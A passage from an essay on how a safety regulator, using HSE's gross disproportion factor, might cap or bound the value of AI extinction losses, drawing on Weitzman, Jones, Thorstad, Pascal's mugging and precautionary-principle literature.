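Uncertainty could also make a cap much weaker than it looks. If an estimate may be out by a factor of three, and the company has not used the pessimistic value, HSE is not convinced by a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor. A cap of 10 then works like a cap of 30. If estimates of extinction risk may be out by a factor of 1,000, the company could not confidently refuse any measure with a ratio below 10,000, including measure 3, which has a ratio of 100. A regulator who wants a real maximum of 10 must therefore account for uncertainty in the estimates and make no further allowance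 for it afterwards.

Aversion to large accidents is the only one of these reasons that grows with the size of the disaster, but it can keep growing without ever passing some maximum. To justify an unlimited factor, someone must argue that the weight given to each death increases without limit as disasters get larger. Under the illustrative growing factor, preventing one expected death is worth up to £20m if the accident would kill 1,000 people, and up to £160 trillion if it would kill everyone. Since each victim's life is worth the same in both cases, the difference must represent something else that extinction destroys, such as future generations or human culture, and those losses are a reason to raise L.

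### Counting severity twice

In HSE's example of the chemical plant, the benefit of preventing the explosion already includes avoiding the 20 deaths. HSE then says that the factor will reflect how serious the consequences are, so the deaths count twice. HSE lets companies count the avoided costs of emergency services, evacuation, decontamination and food bans as benefits. If the regulator also raises the factor because large accidents cause this kind of disruption, it counts the disruption twice.

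A higher factor is legitimate if it represents harm that L leaves out. HSE values 20 deaths at 20 times one death, which omits whatever makes one large accident worse than 20 small ones. A higher factor can roughly allow for the difference. Similarly, the company's valuation of extinction counts only people now alive, so a regulator might use a higher factor as a crude allowance for future generations. But if L already counts 10³⁰ lives, that allowance is no longer needed, and the growing factor would multiply the value of those lives by another 10²⁸.

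Even with ordinary costs, the result depends on whether an item is counted as a cost or a benefit. A company normally deducts any savings on rebuilding from the cost of a safeguard. But if the accident would destroy a plant that protects people, such as one that treats hazardous waste, HSE may want the savings counted as a benefit, and the factor then multiplies them. With D at 10, an expected saving of £1m would justify £10m of spending instead of £1m.

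It would be clearer to put everything bad about extinction into L and keep D for bias and uncertainty in the company's figures. D could then be small, but nothing would limit L.

### Why a cap on D does not prevent fanaticism

Let K be the highest factor the regulator allows, and take any cost C, however large, and any risk reduction Δp above zero, however small. At the factor K, the company must pay as soon as

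L ≥ C ÷ (K × Δp).

If losses have no upper limit, then for any cost and any nonzero probability, some possible catastrophe is bad enough to make the cost compulsory. This is fanaticism about losses. Lowering the cap, K, does not prevent it, because if K is halved, a claimant only has to describe a loss twice as large.

With a factor of 10, the company's duties depend entirely on which lives L includes:

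| Measure | Cost | Most the company must pay if L counts 8 billion lives | Most the company must pay if L counts 10³⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger protection of model weights | £40m | £1.6bn | £2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2. Longer testing before release | £800m | £1.6bn | £2 × 10²⁹ |
| 3. Withdrawal of a product line | £32bn | £3.2bn | £4 × 10²⁹ |
| 4. Removal of a remote pathway | £1bn | £160 | £2 × 10²² |

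The company must adopt measures 1 and 2 if L counts only people now alive, and all four if L counts 10³⁰ lives, as it must with an infinite factor.

The regulator can prevent this by capping D × L at some sum M. The company then never has to pay more than Δp × M, so it may refuse a safeguard whenever Δp is less than C ÷ M, however bad the catastrophe. If M is £1.6 × 10¹⁷, a factor of 10 applied to everyone now alive, the company may refuse any £1bn safeguard that lowers the probability of extinction by less than 6.25 × 10⁻⁹. Measure 4 would have to be more than six million times as effective to reach that threshold.

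The regulator must limit the product D × L, because limiting only D or only L is not enough. HSE lets D fall as a risk becomes less likely, so the remote pathway might warrant a factor of 1 or 2 instead of 10. But D never falls below 1, so the company must always pay up to at least Δp × L, which has no ceiling if L has none. Limiting the product therefore requires limiting L. A limit on L alone would still leave the product infinite under lexical priority, where D is infinite.

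Industrial regulators can usually ignore this problem because a factory can kill only the people within its reach. Rushton described a rule that BP published in 1994 and later revised. A safety measure was worthwhile if it cost less than $1m per life saved, and not worthwhile above $10m except in extraordinary circumstances. Valves to shut off undersea pipelines cost £80m per life saved, far over the limit. The rule works like a cap on the price of each life, but it does not limit the number of lives that someone may claim are at stake. At $10m a life, a claim of 10³⁰ lives would justify spending up to $10²² on measure 4.

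### Choosing and publishing a number

A critic may say that any cap is arbitrary, even where L is finite and everyone agrees on it. Nobody has derived 10 from a theory of safety, and Locke offered his figures only as suggestions. In the four-measure example, however, if L counts present lives, any cap from 5 to just under 100 requires only measures 1 and 2. A cap of 3 would excuse the company from measure 2, so the regulator would have to explain why it chose 10 instead, but a cap of 30 would require the same measures as 10.

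A published cap would also let companies challenge the number and check that the regulator applied it to everyone. Without one, each inspector has to judge when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The Taskforce describes a dispute over a reactor design whose makers wanted to put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

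The government had asked the Taskforce to make approvals faster, so the Taskforce had reason to select cases like this one. But it reports that most ALARP assessments in the nuclear industry rely on qualitative argument, and it wants companies to compare costs and benefits more often. ONR still treats the test as mainly qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis alone. With a published cap, the reactor's makers could at least have shown that the ramp exceeded the cap, and the inspectors would have had to dispute a figure.

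Publishing a maximum factor of 10 could also make 10 the normal factor for risks that warrant only 2. UKOPA already recommends 10 as a default. The Taskforce complains that companies and regulators similarly treat ONR's numerical safety objectives as binding targets, although defenders of the objectives describe them as only a guide for inspectors.

A more serious complaint is that a cap treats extinction like a bad industrial accident, since the same factor of 10 would apply to HSE's explosion, which killed 20 people, and to the death of everyone. But the factor multiplies L, which is £37.1m for the explosion and £1.6 × 10¹⁶ for extinction, so the company would have to spend up to 430 million times as much to reduce the probability of extinction by the same amount.

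A cap also would not entitle the company to run a risk just because reducing it was expensive. A regulator with the power to prohibit intolerable risks could still do so, and ONR accepts that a risk may be unacceptable even when the operator has done everything reasonably practicable.

The complaint is stronger if L counts only people now alive, because the death of all 8 billion is then treated as only 1.3% worse than the death of 7.9 billion. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is much worse than that can raise L without changing the cap. If the regulator valued extinction at 1,000 times the company's figure, a factor of 10 would require measure 3 as well as measures 1 and 2, but the company would have to pay at most £160,000 for measure 4. A cap therefore allows much greater concern about extinction, provided L is not raised without limit.

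### A factor that levels off

A fixed factor of 10 ignores HSE's aversion to large accidents. A factor could reflect that aversion by rising with the number of deaths and then levelling off. If N is the number of deaths, one such function is

D(N) = 1 + 29 × N ÷ (N + 1,000).

The factor starts near 1 and approaches 30, which Rushton said it rarely exceeds. At 1,000 deaths, it is halfway between these values. Both the maximum and the halfway point are illustrative.

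| Deaths (N) | Factor that levels off | Growing factor (N ÷ 100, minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 29.7 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 30.0 | 80 million |
| 10³⁰ | 30.0 | 10²⁸ |

With this function, a company must spend up to 25% more to prevent one accident that would kill ten people than to prevent ten equally likely accidents that would kill one each. Doubling an accident's death toll from 100 to 200 multiplies the maximum spending by 3.2, but doubling it from one million to two million only doubles the maximum, because the disproportion factor has almost stopped rising. For extinction the factor is 30, so the company must adopt measures 1 and 2 and may refuse the others if L counts present lives.

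The halfway point has to be chosen carefully. The function gives HSE's example, an explosion that kills 20 people, a factor of 1.57, much lower than the 10 HSE uses. Lowering the halfway point from 1,000 deaths to 44 would raise the factor to about 10. But preventing one accident with ten deaths would then justify almost four times as much spending as preventing ten accidents with one death each, and a regulator might find that aversion to large accidents too strong.

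The factor should plausibly level off somewhere. A large accident is worse than several small ones partly because it overwhelms hospitals and emergency services, and once a disaster has done that, further deaths cannot overwhelm them again. Other harms, such as the collapse of a government, may begin only at much higher death tolls. The regulator could add these harms to L, or use a function that rises a second time before it levels off.

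No choice of maximum or halfway point protects the company from claims about enormous numbers of lives. Once the factor is close to 30, the required spending rises in proportion to the number of lives claimed, N, and the company must take measure 4 when N reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. That threshold is three times as high with a fixed factor of 10, and about 7.1 billion with the growing factor.

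## Putting an upper limit on the value of what could be lost

A cap on the disproportion factor protects the company from enormous claims only if L also has a limit. Decision theorists obtain such a limit by bounding utility, the weight that an outcome has in a decision, so that no outcome, however terrible, can have more than a certain weight. A regulator could therefore believe that 10³⁰ deaths would be vastly worse than 8 billion and still decide that no catastrophe should count for more than a fixed sum.

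Let B be that sum. One formula for a bounded valuation is

V = B × (1 − e^(−L ÷ B)),

where L is the ordinary valuation, V is the one the regulator uses in its place, and e is about 2.718. While L is small compared with B, V is almost equal to L. As L grows, V rises more and more slowly towards B and never reaches it. In this table, B is £1.6 × 10¹⁶, the company's valuation of everyone now alive.

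| Loss | L | V | V as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's chemical plant explosion | £37.1m | £37.1m | Almost zero |
| 8 million deaths | £1.6 × 10¹³ | £1.599 × 10¹³ | 0.1% |
| 8 billion deaths | £1.6 × 10¹⁶ | £1.01 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |
| 80 billion deaths | £1.6 × 10¹⁷ | £1.5999 × 10¹⁶ | 99.995% |
| 10³⁰ deaths | £2 × 10³⁶ | Just under £1.6 × 10¹⁶ | Almost 100% |

For the explosion, the two valuations differ by about 4p, so the bound would make no practical difference to ordinary industrial safety.

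### A floor that moves with the cost

With D at 10, D × V cannot exceed £1.6 × 10¹⁷, the sum M from the discussion of capped factors. The company may therefore refuse any measure whose Δp is below C ÷ M. This works like a floor under changes in risk, except that the floor for each measure is proportional to its cost.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Floor (C ÷ M) | Δp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger protection of model weights | £40m | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | Above the floor |
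| 2. Longer testing before release | £800m | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | Above the floor |
| 3. Withdrawal of a product line | £32bn | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Below the floor |
| 4. Removal of a remote pathway | £1bn | 6.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | Below the floor |

The company may refuse measures 3 and 4 no matter how many lives anyone says are at stake. A measure above its floor is compulsory only if the catastrophe is bad enough. The death of everyone now alive counts for 63% of B, so the company must pay up to about £1.01bn for a Δp of 10⁻⁸. That is enough to cover measures 1 and 2.

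A moving floor avoids several of the problems with a fixed one. If the company splits measure 1 into 100,000 steps at £400 each, the floor for each step falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each step lowers the risk by 10⁻¹³, forty times the floor, so the company gains nothing by splitting the work. If the company asks to save £1m by raising the risk by 10⁻⁸, the regulator refuses the first request instead of the eleventh. A free safeguard has a floor of zero, so the regulator still has a reason to want it, and even measure 4 would be compulsory if it cost £100.

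### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A regulator may need a limit on losses even if nobody makes extravagant claims about future lives. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that an expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

The theorem starts from uncertainty about how a system works. Climate scientists do not know exactly how much the Earth will warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, and they have no experience of very large increases. Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Suppose that errors in a forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An outcome at least 5 units above the forecast has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If there is also a 1% chance that the true standard deviation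 is 3 units, the probability rises to about 1 in 2,100.

More data would narrow the uncertainty, but we can learn little from it about events far outside past experience. Weitzman argued that the resulting distributions have fat tails, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. He estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for methane escaping from thawing ground. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

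The other part of the theorem concerns how much consumption is worth to people who have almost none. Suppose, as in Martin and Pindyck's simple case, that welfare is −1 divided by consumption, and that consumption is normally 1. In this invented example, each further disaster leaves a tenth as much consumption as the one before and is a fifth as likely.

| Consumption left | Probability | Welfare lost | Probability × welfare lost |
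|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 500 | 99 | 0.20 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 999 | 0.40 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 9,999 | 0.80 |

Each row adds about twice as much to the expected loss as the row above, so the total grows without limit as rows are added. If each disaster were a twentieth as likely as the one before, each row would add about half as much as the one above, and the total would stay small. In Weitzman's fat tails, the probability falls by an ever smaller proportion at each step, so the loss eventually grows faster than the probability falls.

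The theorem itself is about marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, which rises even faster than the losses in the table. If expected marginal utility is infinite, society should give up almost anything today to leave slightly more for people after a disaster. A regulator who applied this to AI would again have an infinite L, and the company could never refuse a safeguard.

### Does the answer depend only on the cap?

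Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting the value of what could be lost. Governments already use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Weitzman proposed a similar figure for the extinction of civilisation, and accepted that the results would depend critically on this figure, which was "presumably very big".

In the invented example, the expected loss depends strongly on where the regulator sets the limit. If it treats no outcome as worse than losing all but a thousandth of consumption, the expected loss is about 0.8. If it moves the limit to a millionth, the expected loss is about 7.1, nine times as much on the same evidence. Almost four-fifths of the 7.1 comes from disasters with a combined probability of 1 in 50,000, which a simulation of 10,000 random futures would probably miss entirely.

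William Nordhaus thought Weitzman had exaggerated the danger. As Rendall describes his argument, a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and scientists and governments who stayed complacent as warning signs appeared. Nordhaus also objected that the welfare formula itself can produce extreme results, and that Weitzman had combined the 22 studies wrongly. He preferred to treat them as repeated observations from one correct model, which makes the extremes less likely.

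Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that he would still find the figures disturbing if the 5% chance of very high climate sensitivity were really 2%. He also argued that Nordhaus's own conclusions depended on an arbitrary choice of formula. Nordhaus's model estimated the damage from extreme heat by extending a formula for small temperature changes, in which extra goods could make up for a hotter planet fairly easily. Another formula could fit the same evidence about mild warming but imply much deeper cuts in emissions. Weitzman thought the worst loss was limited only by something like "the value of statistical civilization as we have known it".

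Nordhaus's criticism of the estimates is reasonable, but a method is not defective just because it depends on a cap. In Rendall's fire insurance example, one adviser puts the annual chance that a house will burn down at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right, so the average chance of fire is 4.6 in 10,000. If a payout would be worth $500,000 to the owner, cover is worth $230 a year, and a premium of $200 is good value. If the payout would be worth only $400,000, cover is worth $184 a year, and the same premium is too high. Every decision about insurance depends on the size of the loss. Climate change and AI are harder cases because civilisation, unlike a house, has no known replacement cost.

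### How much a bounded valuation can justify

The safety budget can still be large when the loss is limited. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives no weight to future generations and values each American life at $10m, a standard figure in US policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

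In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and AI safety for several years. At the end of that period, AI may kill everyone, and safety spending lowers the probability that it does. Jones uses a welfare formula like Martin and Pindyck's, but he adds a constant that gives ordinary life a positive value, and he treats death as the loss of a person's remaining years, so extinction is a finite loss.

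If s is the share of income that society should spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 times annual consumption. The product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

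His full calculation gives larger answers. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5m to $15m. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% of the runs, it was zero.

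Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate rule. Multiply the length of the period in years by the share of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, then by the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, society should spend nothing. In the baseline case it is

10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.

The result would be 0.6 if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large, and 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%.

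The Australian politician Andrew Leigh uses Jones's figures in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) to argue that societies spend too little on survival. But the figures may be too high, because the March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of a decade's spending with the cost of one year's. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. The programme would therefore cost about four times its benefit and fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, though a regulator with a disproportion factor of 10 could still require it.

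If we count the cost of all ten years, the result of Jones's rule falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 3%. The median estimates in AI Impacts' surveys are higher than that, so anyone who accepts them can justify substantial spending without counting future generations. The case is weaker at a risk of 1%, however, than Jones's percentages suggest.

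In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that could outperform people at every economically valuable task. The planner weighs the wealth this AI might create against the chance that it takes control and humanity dies out. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, but if no amount of spending could eliminate it, would often prefer not to develop the AI at all.

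That preference depends on a limit to how good life can become. Suppose that life today has 80% of the greatest possible utility and extinction has none. Even if AI brought perfect abundance, the planner would accept at most a 20% chance of extinction to get it. If utility from consumption had no upper limit, enough abundance could outweigh a 99% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that only unlimited utility overturns their planner's caution, and that even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. A limit on benefits can therefore make a regulator stricter about AI, unlike a limit on losses, which makes it more lenient.

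### When humanity faces other dangers

David Thorstad, a philosopher, offers a reason for a lower valuation that does not depend on choosing a bound. If humanity will go on facing serious risks, preventing one catastrophe may only postpone extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *High risk, low reward* explains the argument with a simple model, in which every century of human life has the same value and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of centuries, including this one, is

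1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1 ÷ r.

Extinction now would mean losing an expected five centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and fifty if it is 2%. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both cases, because a cut from 20% to 10% saves a tenth of five centuries and a cut from 2% to 1% saves a hundredth of fifty. Eliminating this century's risk is worth one century, however high or low the risk is.

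To apply this to the company, suppose that each century contains 8 billion lives at £2m each. With D at 10, its duties would be:

| Continuing risk per century | Expected centuries lost | L | Compulsory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | £8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 and 2 |
| 2% | 50 | £8 × 10¹⁷ | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | £1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | £1.6 × 10²³ | All four |

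People who think humanity will always be in great danger therefore have less reason to spend heavily on any single danger and more reason to look for lasting protection. In the simple model, lowering the risk from 20% to 10% for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected future, while lowering it permanently adds five centuries.

The main objection is that humanity may be living through an unusually dangerous "time of perils". If it survives and the risk then falls close to zero, preventing extinction now could save an enormous future. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall that far. Humanity may not become wise enough to reduce it. Richer societies may want to spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers that money cannot remove. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but would do much less against engineered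 diseases or hostile AI.

Readers who discussed the summary online complained that Thorstad had left out the most important reason many people expect a time of perils, which is that AI that shared human goals could permanently protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and says the questions it raises are too hard to address in one paper. One of his defenders replied that even an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

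Thorstad's argument can greatly reduce the estimate of L, but it cannot set an upper limit on L, so the regulator needs some other reason for one. A regulator who thinks a time of perils is unlikely must still give it some probability, and if the valuation has no upper limit, a one in a billion chance of 10³⁰ future lives is enough to make measure 4 compulsory.

### Losses that count almost alike

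Any bounded scale treats some very different catastrophes as nearly equal. Under the formula for V, the loss of 10³⁰ lives counts for only 1.6 times as much as the loss of 8 billion, so the company would have to spend at most 1.6 times as much to prevent it. If 80 billion lives were at stake, adding 10³⁰ more would raise the valuation by less than 0.01%.

An upper limit can make a regulator reckless once the losses are already huge, which is the timidity that the spectrum argument reveals. Suppose the regulator must choose between losing 80 billion lives for certain and a gamble with a 99.99% chance of losing 10³⁰ lives and a 0.01% chance of losing none. The certain loss counts for 99.995% of B and the gamble for 99.99%, so the limit implies that the regulator should take the gamble.

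As with Wilkinson's ancient Egyptians, earlier losses can affect the result if the regulator puts every loss in history on the same bounded scale. If past disasters count as 8 billion deaths, the extinction of everyone now alive adds only 23% of B to the total, instead of 63%. The most the company must pay for a Δp of 10⁻⁸ then falls from £1.01bn to about £370m, so it may refuse measure 2. If past disasters count as 80 billion deaths, the most it must pay is about £46,000, and it may refuse measure 1 as well. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and many of them died young, so past losses could well be that large.

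The regulator could avoid this by starting the scale at zero for each decision and counting only losses that the decision might cause. An ideally rational planner would find this awkward, because the weight of a disaster would depend on how the planner divided the world into decisions. But a safety regulator already works this way. When HSE assesses a chemical plant, it counts the people an explosion there might kill and ignores earlier explosions elsewhere.

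### Choosing a limit for a reason

A critic may say that the regulator has chosen B only to avoid paying for measure 4. The exact value of B hardly matters for that purpose, because with D at 10, measure 4 becomes compulsory only if the loss counts for at least £10²³. Measure 3 is more sensitive to B, since it becomes compulsory once the loss counts for ten times the company's valuation of everyone now alive. A regulator that set B low enough to excuse the company from withdrawing a product line would need to justify that choice on grounds other than convenience.

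Discounting could set a limit, since economists routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a constant annual loss that continues forever counts for only about twenty times one year's loss. But few regulators would want to defend such a limit because, as Leigh points out in his lecture, applying the same rate to human lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

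The best reason for a limit is that a regulator is responsible only for certain people. HSE counts deaths and injuries among workers and the public. A regulator with a similar duty towards everyone now alive would value extinction at 8 billion times £2m. It would not need the curved formula, because it could value disasters in proportion to the number of people killed, up to the death of everyone. It would have no larger losses to count, so it would never reach the part of the scale where different losses get almost the same value.

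The regulator can accept this reply without believing that future people are worthless. Parliament can value future generations and still leave them to other policies, just as it leaves education to schools rather than safety inspectors. Parliament could also add a finite allowance for them to the regulator's duties. In one version of his model, Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, which triples the total loss. At three times the company's valuation and a factor of 10, measures 1 and 2 are still compulsory. The company would have to pay at most £9.6bn for measure 3 and £480 for measure 4, so it could refuse both.

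But a regulator could also draw its mandate too narrowly. If it counted only the roughly 70 million people who live in Britain, L would be £1.4 × 10¹⁴, and with a factor of 10 the company would have to pay at most £14m for a Δp of 10⁻⁸. The company could then refuse measure 1, which costs £40m and saves 80 lives in expectation around the world. Leigh describes the survival of the species as a global public good, because every country benefits when one country reduces the risk, and each has a reason to let the others pay. If every country's regulator valued its own residents at £2m each and the regulators added their figures together, the limit for the same Δp would be £1.6bn, and the company would have to adopt measures 1 and 2.

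## Requiring evidence before a remote pathway counts

Floors, caps and bounded valuations all change how a regulator responds to a claim about extinction after accepting it. A regulator could instead be harder to convince, either by giving extravagant claims less credence or by refusing to consider a claim until someone supports it with evidence.

### A penalty for claiming to affect many people

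The economist Robin Hanson suggested a discount, known as the leverage penalty, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post about the mugger. If one person decides the fate of N people, at most about one person in N can be in that position. Before seeing any evidence, people should therefore give themselves only about a 1 in N chance of having such influence, so their credence falls in exact proportion to the number of people they are said to affect.

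Suppose a claimant tells the company that measure 4 would protect 10³⁰ lives instead of 8 billion. The number of lives has risen by a factor of 1.25 × 10²⁰, so the company's credence falls by the same factor, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 8 × 10⁻³⁶. The benefit of the measure is then

8 × 10⁻³⁶ × 10³⁰ × £2m = £16,

which is what it was before. The discount also has a justification that does not mention muggers.

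The penalty works less well when the evidence is good. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for $5. When he snaps his fingers, a giant silhouette appears. Anyone whose initial credence in the offer was below one in a googolplex should apparently still be sure that it is bogus. If there is even a one in a trillion chance of hallucinating such a sight, seeing it favours the stranger's story by at most a trillion to one, which is negligible beside a googolplex.

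The penalty also creates a problem for ordinary science. Good evidence that humanity could have 10³⁰ descendants is also evidence that people alive today can affect all of them, so the penalty would require the company to reject that evidence even if the physics behind it is conventional.

Hanson's reasoning also depends on the threat affecting many people. A mugger could instead threaten one person with 10³⁰ years of pain, so the penalty has to count years of life as well as people.

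The response philosophers call "dogmatic" is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The online post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this response as the most promising justification for keeping one's wallet. But the post concedes that people whose credence falls as the stakes rise may still accept some long shots, and that new evidence could make a dismissed claim credible again.

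### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed discounting estimates according to their quality. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticises donors who rely entirely on explicit expected-value formulas in which many inputs are guesses. Karnofsky would treat such an estimate as one unreliable measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what we already know about how much good similar projects do. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior.

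Suppose the company measures each safeguard by the lives it saves per £1m. Most proposals achieve almost nothing and some do harm, so the prior is a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate is x and its standard error is s, the adjusted estimate is

x ÷ (1 + s²).

| Claim | Estimate (x) | Standard error (s) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1, well supported | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
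| Measure 1, poorly supported | 2 | 20 | 0.005 |
| An extravagant claim | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Measure 4 with 10³⁰ future lives | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10⁻¹² |

At £2m a life and a factor of 10, the company must adopt any measure that saves at least 0.05 lives per £1m, so it must adopt the well-supported version of measure 1 and may refuse everything else in the table. If the error is always as large as the estimate, a claim above one life per £1m counts for less the larger it is, and a mugger weakens his case by raising the stakes.

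However, the adjustment may excuse the company from too much. An error ten times as large as the estimate is quite possible for extinction risk, and in the second row it is enough to excuse the company from measure 1.

The adjustment also depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a safeguard that saves 1,000 lives per £1m practically impossible. But a few public health programmes, such as smallpox vaccination, have been far more effective than the rest, and a prior with fatter tails would shrink large estimates much less. The regulator must also judge the error for itself. If it accepted a claimant's word that the estimate of 10¹² had an error of only 1, the adjusted figure would be 5 × 10¹¹.

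Karnofsky has agreed that his adjustment does not defeat the case for charities that work to prevent extinction. He thinks it defeats the case for charities that rely on having some chance of making a difference, without giving a strong argument that they can. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly argues that people should hesitate more to act on a probability estimate when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it.

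### When the argument itself may be wrong

Both discounts depend on arguments that might contain mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what this means for very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

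P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

about a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The flaw contributes more than the calculation whenever the risk would be above about one in a million if the calculation were wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg mention the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

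The company should therefore doubt its figure of 10⁻¹⁵ for the remote pathway. If the disproportion factor is 10 and only present lives count, measure 4 becomes compulsory when the pathway's probability is at least 6.25 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's reasons for dismissing the pathway are wrong. The company may still refuse the measure unless the pathway's probability, if those reasons are wrong, is above about 1 in 160,000.

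Model error weakens the leverage penalty much more. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Hanson's reasoning is mistaken, and that if it is, the company would give the claim about 10³⁰ lives a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The company's overall credence in the claim must then be at least 10⁻¹⁸. Even at that minimum, Measure 4 saves 10¹² lives in expectation, worth two billion times its cost. The company can therefore use the penalty to resist the mugger only if it is almost certain that the penalty is correct, or if L has a limit.

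A small chance of error can outweigh even a confidently claimed benefit if the benefit is tiny. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis of measure 4 has missed a side effect that would raise the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹¹. The expected harm is 10⁻¹⁴, ten times the benefit, so the company cannot be confident that the measure lowers the risk at all. A larger claimed effect is less sensitive to error. If there were an even chance that the argument for measure 1 was flawed and the measure did nothing, its expected Δp would only halve, and it would still be worth twice its cost.

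### What counts as a good reason

Since it is hard to justify a low enough credence, a regulator may prefer a rule about which claims it will consider. Manson analysed precautionary principles as having three parts: a damage condition, which specifies how bad the possible effect must be; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much we must know about the danger; and a remedy. The catastrophe principle he attacked has the weakest knowledge condition of all, since it requires only that the effect be possible.

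The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several stronger conditions. Steel would use the least demanding knowledge condition that does not lead the principle to recommend against its own precautions. Randall would vary the strength of evidence required from threat to threat, and would accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to reveal more about the danger. David Resnik requires a threat to be plausible, which he judges by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power. A threat can be plausible in his sense even if we think it will almost certainly not happen.

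HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) limits the precautionary principle to cases where there is good reason, based on evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis", to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and where the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be that a similar activity is known to be dangerous, or that there is a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would occur, which other experts may need to review.

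A hazard that someone can describe but cannot support in either way fails this test. The claimant cannot meet the test by raising the number of lives at stake, because doing so does not show how the harm would happen. Finding a mechanism that survives expert review may take years.

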